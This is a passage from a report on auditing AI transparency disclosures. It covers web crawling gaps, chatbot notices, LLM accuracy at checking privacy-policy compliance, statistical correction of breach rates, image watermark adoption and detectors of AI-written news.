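The researchers suggest several reasons for the gap. Some pages contained almost no text until a script in the browser filled them in. Some links led to PDFs that the program could not read. Other statements were in longer documents, where the text loaded only when a visitor scrolled down or clicked on a section. Sometimes several links led to the same statement, so not every extra link was an extra statement.

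A person using a browser would barely notice most of these obstacles. A crawler can deal with them by running the page's scripts, scrolling to the bottom, opening every collapsed section and using a separate program to read PDFs. But each step takes time, and a crawler that skips one may save an empty file without reporting an error.

The links came from a search of every address ending in ".gov.au", including those of bodies outside the policy. The team therefore had more confidence in the 101 statements it found later by searching each body's own website.

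Even that search, by software and by hand, missed the statement of the Bureau of Meteorology, the national weather service. Weatherall and colleagues suspect the statement was already on a test version of the Bureau's new website while they were searching the old one. They call this speculation, because the DTA had not given them the link it received from the Bureau.

If they are right, the hand check failed because it started from the same web address as the software. A better check would start from the organisation's name, use a general search engine and, if that failed, ask the organisation directly.

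### Notices that appear only in use

A chatbot notice may not be on any page that a crawler can save. In *Examining Transparency Requirements for AI-Based Chatbots and Websites*, Vesala, Rauti and colleagues (2026) looked for such notices by hand on the websites of Finland's 21 wellbeing services counties, the public bodies that run health and social care. Twelve of the counties had a working chatbot.

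The researchers asked each chatbot the same scripted questions in English and Finnish. They asked about a common cold and chest pain, and tried to get medical advice. They also recorded what each chatbot displayed before the conversation began and read the website's privacy policy.

Only one of the 12 chatbots opened with a greeting that described it as AI-powered. None of the privacy policies mentioned the chatbots or the use of AI, so a crawler that collected only policies would have missed the one notice that existed. The EU's chatbot rule did not yet apply when the team did this work, so the missing notices were not breaches.

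The team could not always tell whether a chatbot was an AI system. Two of the twelve clearly used generative AI, including the only one with a notice. The other ten seemed to follow fixed menus and keywords, but some ran on products that their makers advertise as AI. The share of AI chatbots with a notice could be from one in twelve to one in two, depending on how an auditor classifies those ten.

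Language also mattered in the first test, where one chatbot recognised the cold only when the researchers described it in Finnish, and the chest pain only when they described it in English. An auditor who tested only in English might misjudge what a chatbot can do, or miss a notice that appears only in the Finnish version.

To repeat this study across thousands of sites, an auditor would need software that can open a chat window, type and respond to what appears. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand tested an agent on a similar but longer task in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*. They used the websites of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. The brokers had registered with California's privacy agency as covered by the law, so the researchers knew every site was in scope.

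The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, searched each of 456 sites for how Californians could ask to see their data. It filled in any online form far enough to reveal all the questions, but did not submit it. Then it judged whether the site used any of eight manipulative designs, known as dark patterns, such as hiding instructions or demanding unnecessary identification.

The team first tried the agent on 100 sites that people had already examined, then on the other 356. The agent's own software reported that it had completed 95% of the first group and 89% of the second. After checking for problems such as forms that the agent had left half open, the researchers reduced these figures to 87% and 79%, or 81% overall. The agent had therefore failed on nearly 90 sites, for these reasons:

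| Reason | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The browser crashed, the network failed or time ran out | 26.7% |
| The site blocked the agent, for example with a puzzle | 25.8% |
| The agent found the form but did not reveal all of it | 24.4% |
| The agent could not find how to make a request | 10.1% |
| The instructions were in a format it could not use, such as some PDFs | 7.8% |
| The agent's own plans or records broke down | 5.1% |

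A better language model might complete more forms, but over half of the failures came from crashes and blocking. The researchers chose not to disguise the agent or get around security measures, because doing so could undermine protections websites rely on. Regulators and researchers who make the same choice will have to accept some gaps or send a person to the blocked sites.

When the agent can't find a request form, the result is especially hard to interpret. The site might have hidden the form, a practice the audit was looking for, or the agent might have searched badly. Sun and colleagues counted these cases as failures and left them out when calculating how common each dark pattern was. That avoids false accusations, but it may make the sites look better than they are, because the audit drops the hardest ones to use.

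On the sites it completed, the agent agreed with the human labels 86.7% of the time and detected 74.4% of the dark patterns they recorded. It was weakest at noticing hidden information, detecting only 40.5% of cases. This is a bad sign for finding AI disclosures, since a statement buried behind vague links poses the same kind of problem.

The human labels were not completely reliable either. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two people scored 0.52 on their first 20 sites. After discussing their disagreements, they scored 0.74 on another 20. One of them then labelled the remaining 60 alone.

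Nobody knows how repeatable the agent's judgements are, because the researchers ran it only once on each site. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and an agent that clicks a different link may see different evidence. Some failed visits might also have succeeded on a second attempt. A regulator could easily afford to test repeatability, since three runs on all 456 sites would cost about $711 at the study's average of $0.52 a site.

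A chatbot audit should be simpler than this because it involves no long form. It would still face crashes and blocking, and it would need a reliable way to tell a closed chat window from a website with no chatbot.

### What an audit should report

Published crawling studies often leave out details that others would need to repeat the crawl. Jueckstock and colleagues take this criticism from *Apophanies or Epiphanies?* (Ahmad, Dar and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed the crawling methods in published research and showed that the choice of crawler affects the results.

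An audit of AI disclosures should at least report which countries its visits came from and whether the crawler used a cloud or home connection. The crawler should run from at least one place where the rule applies. The auditor should also report how the crawler handled consent banners and which languages it used.

The report should state how many times the crawler visited each site, how far apart the visits were and how the auditor treated conflicting results. Three visits on different days would catch many temporary faults. If a disclosure appears on any visit, the organisation has published it, although a disclosure that often fails to load may still be a problem for readers.

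Failures need their own category, separate from missing disclosures:

| What happened | How to record it |
|---|---|
| The crawler found a disclosure and extracted its text | Found |
| The crawler found a likely disclosure but extracted little or no text | Unreadable, for a person to open |
| The site refused the crawler, showed a puzzle or did not load | Failed, with the reason |
| The crawler searched the site without errors and found nothing | Apparently missing |

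Finally, people should check a random sample of the sites where the crawler found no disclosure. Suppose an auditor crawls the sites of 1,000 organisations that are all in scope. The crawler finds disclosures on 700 sites, fails on 60 and finds nothing on the other 240. The auditor picks 100 of those 240 at random, and people searching from each organisation's name find disclosures for 15.

If the same proportion holds for all 240, the crawler missed about 36 disclosures. The share of organisations with a disclosure is therefore about 74% if none of the 60 failed sites has one and about 80% if all of them do, compared with the crawler's raw result of 70%. Because the sample was only 100, the true number of missed disclosures could easily be anywhere from 22 to 56.

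The auditor should also publish the reasons for the 15 mistakes. If 12 of the disclosures were in PDFs, for example, it would be worth fixing the PDF reader and rerunning the crawl before naming any organisation as non-compliant.

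## How accurately language models judge disclosures

Once a crawler has saved a disclosure, software has to check whether it contains what the rule requires. This used to take a specialised program for each kind of document. Language models can now do much of this work from written instructions (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, 2026).

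Researchers have tested language models mainly on privacy policies, which are far more numerous than AI disclosures. The results are still relevant to AI rules, partly because the GDPR, much like Australia's new duty, requires organisations to tell people about automated decision-making.

### From a legal duty to a verdict

An auditor first turns the law into yes-or-no questions that a model can answer. For *Evaluating Privacy Policies under Modern Privacy Laws At Scale* (Xie, Ramakrishnan and Li, 2025), three privacy experts read the GDPR and nine US state laws and listed 34 clauses that a policy may have to contain, such as one stating how long the company keeps personal data.

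The wording of each question can change the result. Suppose that Tallow Creek, the invented lender whose program rejects loan applications, writes in its privacy policy that "automated tools help us assess your application". Tallow Creek passes if the auditor asks whether the policy mentions automation. But the Australian duty requires it to say what kinds of decisions its program makes alone, and it fails if the auditor asks whether the policy does that.

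The next step is to divide the text. Xie and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, often overlooked clauses when given a whole policy, so they cut each policy at its headings into pieces of at most 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). This may be unnecessary with a newer model. In *Overcoming Language Barriers*, Nenadic, Rodriguez and Calandrino (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 each policy in full and asked all their questions in a single request.

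If the evidence is spread over many documents, a search can first retrieve the passages most likely to answer each question. This keeps costs down, but the model cannot find an item that the search left out, so the audit will report it as missing.

The model then answers each question and quotes the words that support its answer. Software can check that the quotation appears in the document, and a person can quickly judge whether it answers the question. Quotations help least when the model flags an item as missing, because there is nothing to quote and a person has to read the whole document to confirm the breach.

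Researchers compare a language model's answers with labels from experts. For *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies* (2025), Cory, Raschke and colleagues collected 703,791 English-language policies linked from app pages in Google's Play Store. They chose 200 for experts to label against 21 GDPR requirements. Two reviewers checked each passage independently, and a jury settled their disagreements. Each reviewer needed about 15 minutes per policy. At that rate, having two reviewers label the full collection would take about 350,000 hours of work.

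The reviewers saved time by correcting a model's annotations instead of writing their own from scratch. They may have missed some of the same things the model did, which would make the models look more accurate than they are.

The 200 policies were also easier to read than many disclosures. While building the collection, Cory and colleagues dropped 3,618 PDFs, about 368,000 documents in other languages and about 86,000 pages on which their software could not identify the main text. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well models read the PDFs in which some Australian agencies publish their AI statements.

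### Accuracy by requirement

These studies report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of the items present that the model finds). A perfect F1 score is 1, and low precision or low recall reduces it. Cory and colleagues tested eight models, of which OpenAI's GPT-4o did best. It had a precision of 69%, a recall of 78% and an F1 score of 0.73 when deciding which requirements a passage addressed.

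The table shows F1 scores for individual requirements from three studies, each of which used a different task. Llama identified whether a short passage contained a required item, GPT-4o marked the exact words, and GPT-5 determined whether the item appeared anywhere in the policy.

| Requirement | Llama 3.1 70B (Xie and colleagues) | GPT-4o (Cory and colleagues) | GPT-5 (Nenadic and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
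| Contact details | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.83 to 0.95, including the organisation's identity |
| Purposes of using the data | 0.91 | 0.49 | Above 0.90 in nearly every language |
| Right to have data erased | 0.97 | 0.32 | Above 0.90 in nearly every language |
| Right to complain to a regulator | 0.95 | 0.67 | Above 0.90 in nearly every language |
| How long the organisation keeps data | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.39 | Not tested |
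| Where the data came from | 0.84 | 0.41 | Not tested |
| Automated decision-making | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.33 to 0.73 |

GPT-4o did well on short items such as an email address, but badly on items that take a sentence or more to express, partly because it lost marks for quoting too much or too little. These errors don't matter to an auditor who only wants to know whether a policy mentions the right to erasure.

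Models score between 0.33 and 0.94 on automated decision-making, the requirement closest to the AI rules. Llama's high score comes from 100 short passages, half of which mentioned automated decisions. GPT-5's test was more realistic, using 120 whole policies in German, French, Italian and English, only 15 of which mentioned them. With three or four cases in each language, a single mistake changes the score a lot, and Nenadic and colleagues advise interpreting it with caution.

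A newer model is not always better at every task. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on several requirements but scored 0.40 lower on automated decision-making in English and 0.33 lower in Italian, although chance could explain these drops. All the models in the table are more than a year old, and their successors probably make fewer mistakes overall. An auditor should still test the chosen model on the audit's own questions, and test again after changing models.

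A high average score can include results based on very little evidence. Xie and colleagues report a mean F1 score of 0.94 over their 34 clauses. Llama scored 1.00 on one of these, a notice that the company sells biometric data, but the researchers had found only one real example to test it on.

Most of the test sets contained equal numbers of passages with and without the clause. In a real policy, a clause may appear in only one passage out of 20, so the model has many more chances to find it where it is absent. Suppose a model wrongly finds a clause in 6% of the passages that lack it, and a policy of 20 passages never mentions it. The chance that the model correctly finds it in none of them is 0.94²⁰, or 29%. An auditor who passes a policy whenever the model finds the clause at least once would miss 71% of the real breaches.

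The opposite problem arises when an organisation has to satisfy many requirements. The National Lighthouse Office, the invented agency from the start of this report, covers all nine items in the Australian standard. If a model correctly recognises each item 95% of the time, the chance that it recognises all nine is 0.95⁹, or 63%. The model would wrongly flag more than a third of the agencies with complete statements.

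Both calculations assume that mistakes occur at random. Mistakes probably cluster in badly written documents, which would make both figures less extreme. The calculations still show why an auditor should measure accuracy on the final verdict as well as on each question.

### Trials on AI disclosures

There is much less evidence from AI disclosures themselves. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual scorecard for the companies that build large AI models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Seven companies sent in their own reports, and the research team gathered the information on the other six.

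The researchers tried using AI agents to look for this information. The agents found useful material but could not completely replace the team's own search. Staff reviewed every item the agents retrieved, so the agents did not set the published scores.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) automated both the search and the scoring. For each item in their framework, a program searches the web for documentation about an AI model. Three language models then classify what it finds, by majority vote, as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 AI models cost less than $3 in total.

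This shows that such an audit is cheap, but not how accurate it is. The paper does not name the three language models or compare their labels with human ones. It describes the pipeline as "validated" on many kinds of AI model, using the word to mean that the pipeline ran successfully on all of them.

The Atlas puts the compliance of xAI, the developer of Grok, at about 80%, while the index gives the company 14 points out of 100, the joint lowest score. This doesn't prove that the language models misread xAI's documents, because the two projects score different things. The Atlas gives 45% of its marks for critical risks and safety evaluations, whereas the index also covers training data, computing power and how people use the model in detail. To check whether the language models were right, someone would have to answer the Atlas's own questions by hand for a sample of the AI models it scored.

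Pan and colleagues made a very small check of this kind for their collection of 101 Australian transparency statements. They asked GPT-5 whether each statement followed four pieces of government advice on plain language: use simple words, avoid unexplained jargon, address the reader directly and use inclusive language. GPT-5 did not judge whether the statements contained the nine items the standard requires.

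One researcher then labelled ten randomly chosen instances by hand. Agreement with GPT-5, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70, and the team went on to use GPT-5's labels for the full collection. Kappa is calculated as:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.70 means the two judges agreed 85% of the time. If each of the ten instances was a whole statement, there were 40 answers to compare. The true agreement could easily be anywhere from 71% to 93%, and kappa from about 0.4 to 0.9. If the ten instances were single answers, the range would be wider.

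The overall kappa also obscures the fact that GPT-5 gave the same answer every time on two of the questions, deciding that none of the 101 statements used simple words and that all of them used inclusive language. When one judge's answers never vary, kappa for that question is zero if the other judge's answers vary and undefined if they don't. The check therefore can't show that GPT-5 could tell a simply worded statement from a complicated one. GPT-5 objected to words such as "assess" and "prepare", which many readers would consider simple.

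Some companies now use online tools to check their own compliance with the EU's AI Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools and found that only two relied on AI. One was a custom version of ChatGPT and the other was a largely scripted chatbot. Eight were questionnaires.

The team answered each of the eight questionnaires for six imaginary AI systems, including an online shop's chatbot, and analysed the 48 resulting reports. Many reports used conditional language or repeated the law without explaining what to do next. They often did not establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, although the Act assigns different duties to each. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on these tools may create a "false sense of compliance".

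The questionnaires rely on users' descriptions of their own systems, so they do not test whether a language model can read a published disclosure. A company that misunderstands its own chatbot will give the wrong answers and receive the wrong advice. An outside auditor could not use such a questionnaire without knowing the internal facts it asks about.

### Correcting the compliance rate

An auditor who knows how often a model is wrong can correct the overall result. For example, an audit might cover 10,000 organisations, all in scope, of which 500 are in breach. A model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would correctly flag 450 of the 500 and wrongly flag 5% of the other 9,500, which is 475.

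| | In breach | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The audit reports a breach rate of 9.25%, when the true rate is 5%. Fewer than half of the flags are correct, even though the model judges more than nine in ten organisations correctly. Compliant organisations are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces more flags than the real breaches do.

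To correct the rate, let *p* be the true share of organisations in breach. Flags come from two groups, the breaches that the audit catches and the compliant organisations that it wrongly accuses:

raw rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying this out and collecting the terms that contain *p* gives:

raw rate = *p* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

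Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0425 / 0.85, which is 5%.

The formula requires sensitivity and specificity, which nobody can calculate from an F1 score alone. The terms are also easy to confuse, because a "yes" in the privacy studies means that the model has found an item, while a flag in an audit means that an item is missing. High recall in those studies therefore corresponds to high specificity in an audit.

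The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. Suppose the auditor estimated specificity by testing the model on 200 compliant organisations, and the model wrongly flagged 10. The true specificity could easily be anywhere from 91% to 97%. With the same raw rate of 9.25%, the corrected breach rate would be anywhere from 0.3% to 7.5%. Testing on 2,000 compliant organisations would narrow that range to between about 4% and 6%. When breaches are rare, an auditor should therefore spend most of the labelling budget on compliant organisations.

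The formula can also give impossible answers. If the audit had flagged only 4% of organisations, the corrected rate would be −1.2%. In a small audit this might be chance, but in a large one it suggests that the true specificity is higher than 95%. The formula divides by zero if sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%. In that case the model flags compliant and non-compliant organisations equally often, so its flags contain no information about breaches.

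A model's error rates on one kind of organisation may not hold for another. A model that does well on large companies' English policies may do worse on a small firm's policy in Italian. The auditor should measure the error rates on a random sample of the disclosures being audited, or separately for each language and type of organisation.

No correction can show which of the 925 flags are wrong. Checking them all by hand at five minutes each would take about 77 hours.

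Errors matter less in comparisons if the error rates stay the same. If the true breach rate falls from 5% to 3%, the raw rate falls from 9.25% to 7.55%. The audit slightly understates the improvement, at 1.7 percentage points instead of 2, but gets the direction right.

Nenadic and colleagues used GPT-5 in this way to compare privacy policies from August and October 2023, before and after a revision of Swiss privacy law took effect that September. Among websites aimed only at Switzerland, the share mentioning each item rose by 2.4 to 6.7 percentage points, except for the purposes of data use, which most policies already stated. Among similar websites in neighbouring EU countries, no share changed by more than 0.8 points. A constant error in the model could not explain why the Swiss policies changed more.

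This protection disappears if the auditor changes models between rounds. Suppose a new model has a specificity of 97% instead of 95%. The raw rate would fall from 9.25% to 7.35% even if no organisation had changed its behaviour. An auditor who has saved the old documents can avoid this by running the new model on the documents from both rounds.

### Model error and vague rules

Some disagreements between a model and an expert arise because the rule is vague, not because the model made a mistake. Experts can also disagree with each other about such rules, as with the Australian standard on monitoring, and a better language model would not resolve these disagreements.

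Before testing GPT-5, Nenadic and colleagues measured how well their annotators agreed with one another. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, where values above 0.80 indicate strong agreement. Alpha was 0.93 on whether a policy mentioned the right to complain to a regulator. It was only 0.67 on the seemingly simple question of whether a policy gave the organisation's identity and contact details, even after the annotators had refined their instructions. GPT-5's F1 score on that question differed between French (0.83) and Italian (0.95).

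GPT-5 scored lowest on the question about automated decision-making, although the annotators agreed well on it, with an alpha of 0.83. Their agreement makes vague wording an unlikely explanation for the low scores. The shortage of examples or real mistakes by the model are more likely explanations.

Experts also make plain errors. When Nenadic's team reviewed the labels GPT-5 disagreed with, it found 21 mistakes by the annotators, just under 2% of all their labels. One annotator had overlooked a sentence about automated decisions that cited the relevant article of the GDPR. The team corrected these labels before calculating the scores. Since it reviewed only the disagreements, it could not find mistakes that the annotator and GPT-5 shared. The corrections could therefore only raise GPT-5's scores, although the team reports that GPT-5 also did well against the original labels.

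The high scores in the privacy studies are less reassuring than they look because the researchers left out some of the hardest questions. Nenadic and colleagues dropped a question about data protection officers because policies used inconsistent terms for them, and one about how long organisations keep data because it did not suit a yes-or-no answer. Xie and colleagues left out the GDPR's requirement to explain the "legitimate interests" behind the use of data, which they considered the law's most ambiguous clause. Cory and colleagues included that requirement, and GPT-4o scored 0.30 on it.

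Researchers can choose their questions, but an auditor measuring compliance with a whole rule cannot skip the vague parts. The auditor can at least find out how much of the disagreement comes from the rule. Suppose two experts independently label 200 statements on whether they adequately describe monitoring, and they agree on 170 and disagree on 30. If the model gives the agreed answer for 165 of the 170, its error rate on those statements is about 3%.

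For the other 30 statements, no answer would satisfy both experts. If the auditor had hired only one of them, the model would probably have been marked wrong on about half of those as well. The auditor would have reported about 20 mistakes, an error rate of 10%, and might have wasted money on a better model when the rule needed a clearer definition.

Clearer questions can reduce this problem. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each indicator a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good disclosure. A private auditor who does the same for a law has to interpret it, and a court or regulator may disagree with that interpretation. It is safest to publish the instructions and report results for both a strict and a lenient reading. If 55% of statements pass on the strict reading and 85% on the lenient one, compliance is somewhere between the two until the regulator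 says which reading is right.

### Whether voting among models helps

How much a vote among several models reduces mistakes depends on whether the models make the same ones. Suppose three models, each with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, audit the 10,000 organisations. The table shows the two extremes.

| Rule for flagging | If the models err independently | If the models make identical errors |
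|---|---|---|
| One model | 450 correct flags, 475 wrong | 450 correct flags, 475 wrong |
| At least two of three agree | 486 correct flags, 69 wrong | 450 correct flags, 475 wrong |
| All three agree | 365 correct flags, 1 wrong | 450 correct flags, 475 wrong |

Real models fall somewhere in between. They have probably learned from much of the same text, and an ambiguous sentence is likely to mislead several of them. In Cory and colleagues' tests, all eight models scored 0.30 or less at marking legitimate interests and 0.42 or less at marking where data came from. This suggests a common weakness, although models can do equally badly on a requirement without misreading the same passages.

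Six of the eight models in the same study became less accurate at identifying requirements after reviewing and correcting their own initial labels, because they added more wrong labels than they removed. Llama 3.3 70B's F1 score fell from 0.64 to 0.54, while GPT-4o's barely changed. In the published version of the study, Cory, Rieder and colleagues (2026) had more success by splitting the task into smaller steps. They added retrieval and a separate step that classified each passage, which improved accuracy most for well-structured requirements.

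Shared errors do more damage when researchers treat the models' consensus as the truth. The Open Privacy Policy Taxonomy project used the consensus of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to label 123 privacy policies. Using models from three companies probably makes identical mistakes less common. But if researchers test another model against these labels, any mistake all three made will count as the right answer, and a model that avoids it will be marked wrong.

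Votes are more useful for deciding which documents people should read. If two models pass a statement and the third fails it, the wording may be vague or one of the models may have missed something, and an expert can find out which. The expert should also read a random sample of the statements on which all three agreed, because checking only disagreements would miss any mistakes that all three models made.

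That sample can show whether voting is worth the cost. Suppose that two models each wrongly flag 50 of the same 1,000 compliant organisations. If their errors were independent, they would share only two or three of those mistakes. If they share 30, a vote between similar models will remove far fewer false flags than the independent column shows, and the money would be better spent on clearer questions or more human checks.

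## Whether the published disclosures are true

To test whether a disclosure is true, an auditor needs evidence from outside it, such as how the organisation's website behaves or what its AI system produces. The disclosure must also be specific enough to be disproved. An auditor can quickly test "we set no advertising cookies if you opt out" with a browser, but "we take privacy seriously" is consistent with almost any conduct.

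Privacy research gives some idea of how often words and conduct differ when outsiders can check both.

### Privacy promises and cookies

Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal (2026), in *PrivAudit*, tested 998 websites in this way. They first worked out which sites California's privacy law covers, using company revenue from a business database and public records of each organisation's type. They judged that the law covers 602 of the sites and not the other 396.

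The team then collected the sites' 933 privacy policies (some sites share one). They used GPT-4o to record what each company promised, such as whether it sells personal data and whether it honours Global Privacy Control. On 100 hand-labelled policies, its answers matched the researchers' labels 97% of the time.

In mid-2025, a browser in California opened each home page under six privacy settings, including one with no protection and one that sent the Global Privacy Control signal. The software recorded the cookies and used public databases to sort them by purpose, but it could not classify 29% of them. The researchers focused on targeting cookies, which companies use for advertising. In a check of 171 common cookies, the software had sorted 94% correctly, and most of its mistakes were targeting cookies it had missed.

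Of the covered sites, 163 promised in a policy to honour the signal. The researchers had cookie data for 151 of these, and 110 set targeting cookies both with and without the signal. On 43 of the 110 (39%), the number of targeting cookies did not fall when the browser sent the signal. On another 15, it fell by less than a fifth.

The 39% probably overstates the share of sites that broke their promise. The 110 sites don't include those that stopped setting targeting cookies completely, which kept the promise best. Dividing the 43 by all 151 gives 28%, but this could be too low because some of the 151 may never have set any targeting cookies. The share of sites that had targeting cookies to remove and removed none is therefore between 28% and 39%.

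The team also found that, of the 187 covered sites that denied selling personal data and set cookies, 95 (51%) set targeting cookies controlled by another company as soon as the page loaded. Californian law distinguishes selling data from sharing it for targeted advertising, so a company may truthfully deny selling data while letting advertisers track its visitors. Dawoud and colleagues treat such mismatches as reasons for a person to investigate, not as evidence of violations. They crawled the sites only once, and cookie counts vary between visits, so a small change on one site could be due to chance.

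Their most useful finding for AI audits is that a company's score for the wording of its policy was no guide to how much it tracked visitors. GPT-4o rated the policies of 394 covered sites highly for completeness and usability. Of these sites, 172 (44%) set at least five targeting cookies on the first visit, and the median number was the same as for all the sites. Like the research on cookie banners, this suggests that an audit of wording alone could mislead.

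Most companies also avoided promises that someone could disprove by testing the site in a browser. About 71% of the covered policies did not mention whether the site honoured the signal, and fewer than 2% of all policies explained in detail how the site's cookies depended on consent.

### Marks in AI-generated images

An auditor can check whether an image generator adds a machine-readable mark by generating an image and testing it for the mark, without relying on the provider's statements. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, did this with 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking duty applied. They chose the generators from search results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

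The team made at least two images with each generator. One prompt was "A PhD student", and the other asked for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then inspected each file's metadata, ran two publicly available watermark detectors, and used a verification tool for C2PA, an industry standard for attaching signed records of origin to files.

They counted 19 of the 50 generators (38%) as using a machine-readable mark. Five of the 19 marked only some images, so only 14 (28%) did so consistently. Companies that had built their own models did much better than the rest:

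| Type of generator | Number tested | With a mark in at least some images |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own model | 10 | 8 |
| Another developer's model, or a model hosted on Hugging Face | 40 | 11 |

Many of the smaller services used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which offer an invisible watermark, but the team often could not detect it in the services' images. A company that builds on a model that offers a watermark cannot assume that its own product adds one.

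Visible labels were even rarer. Only four generators (8%) always put one on the deepfake. Another five made the label optional or removed it for paying customers.

These results depend partly on the providers' own claims. Rijsbosch and colleagues counted a generator as marked if they detected a mark or if the provider's documentation described one, so a provider that falsely claimed to use a watermark could have passed. The team could also have missed real watermarks, because it could only detect those with a public detector. Meta, for example, had described an invisible watermark but had not released the software to read it.

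Two images are also a small sample. If a generator marks half of its images at random, the chance that neither of two images has a mark is one in four. With ten images, the chance that none has a mark falls to about one in a thousand.

Company announcements are a poor substitute for testing. *AI Watermarking* (2026) lists only Google, Meta and Amazon as known to have deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025. Rijsbosch's team had already found invisible watermarks in Stability AI's own image generator and in six other generators whose providers had not disclosed them.

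*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that about 190 signatories of a code of practice under the AI Act have committed to offering detection systems. But the paper points out that the Act does not require an independent audit of the marks or a detector outside the provider's control. An auditor may have to upload a picture to the provider's website and trust the answer.

The auditor can at least test the detector, for example by uploading 100 new images from the provider's generator and 100 ordinary photographs in random order. If the detector finds a mark in 98 of the generated images and none of the photographs, it works on new files. If it finds a mark in nearly everything, a positive result is almost no evidence that an image came from the generator.

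Pictures found online remain a poor test because they may have lost their marks. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that platforms could treat missing metadata as suspicious only if genuine photographs also carried metadata.

### AI-written text without a disclosure

Much of the text published online has no mark that outsiders can read to tell whether AI wrote it. Researchers therefore use detectors, programs that estimate this from word choice and sentence structure.

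Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detector called Pangram on 186,507 articles. The articles came from the websites of 1,528 newspapers between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mix of AI-written and human-written passages, or 9.1% in total. Among newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, the total was 1.7%.

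The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, to see whether the author had disclosed using AI. Only seven had. They also looked for each newspaper's policy on AI:

| Newspaper's public policy | Number of newspapers |
|---|---|
| Allows some use of AI | 12 |
| Bans AI | 2 |
| None found | 186 |

The last group is the largest, which limits what the study can show about false statements. A newspaper with no policy and no label has told its readers nothing about AI, so a flagged article is evidence of nondisclosure rather than a false statement. Only the two newspapers with a ban had clearly made a public commitment that a flagged article would contradict.

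Researchers have also used detectors on academic papers and peer reviews. Russell and colleagues cite several such studies, including one by Evanko and Natale that used Pangram on cancer research. If a journal requires authors to declare AI use, researchers can compare the detector's result for each paper with whether the paper includes a declaration.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used a free version of Pangram to test 10,000 English-language pages from the wider web, collected in July 2026. Pangram found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. The share was 35% among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but only 10% to 15% of pages had a date. The researchers did not check how many pages disclosed the use of AI.

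An auditor can find some evidence of AI writing without judging individual pages. Bestvater and colleagues counted words that language models tend to overuse, such as "delve", "pivotal" and "tapestry". Their frequency on dated pages rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in 2026. People also use these words, so an auditor could cite the increase as a sign that AI writing had spread, but not to accuse a particular author.

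### What a flag shows about one organisation

All detectors wrongly flag some text that people wrote. To estimate how often Pangram does this, Russell's team ran it on 5,029 newspaper opinion articles published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write one. It flagged five, a false positive rate of 0.1%. This is low, but a hundred times the 0.001% that Pangram Labs reports for news text. The company also employs some of the study's authors, which makes the test on old articles more valuable than the company's own figure.

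If Pangram wrongly flags 0.1% of human-written articles, about 170 of its 17,059 flags in the main sample would be mistakes. This counts as human-written the roughly 169,000 articles that it either judged to be human-written or flagged by mistake. Errors in about 1% of flags barely change the overall estimate, but a few mistakes matter much more in an estimate for a single newspaper.

Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles a year, all written without AI. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of them, so an auditor who published a list of every newspaper with a flagged article would probably accuse this one unfairly. If the detector flagged 150 of the articles, chance could not explain the result, but the auditor should still check whether the newspaper's house style causes false positives.

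This problem also affects the 200 articles that Russell's team read. Taking one article from each newspaper gives more weight to newspapers with only one or two flags, whose flags are more likely to be mistakes. More than 1% of the 200 could therefore be false positives.

A second detector can reduce the risk. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero, another commercial detector, on 500 articles that Pangram had flagged and 500 that it had not. GPTZero gave the same result as Pangram for 98% of the unflagged articles but only 78% of the flagged ones. Much of the mismatch probably came from articles that mixed human and AI writing.

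The web study found a similar pattern when it compared the free version of Pangram with the company's main product. According to the methodology published by Pew Research Center, where Bestvater and colleagues work, the two agreed on 96% of pages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. Most of that agreement was on pages that both models classified as human-written. If both models flagged the same number of pages, these figures imply that each classified as human-written more than a third of the pages that the other flagged.

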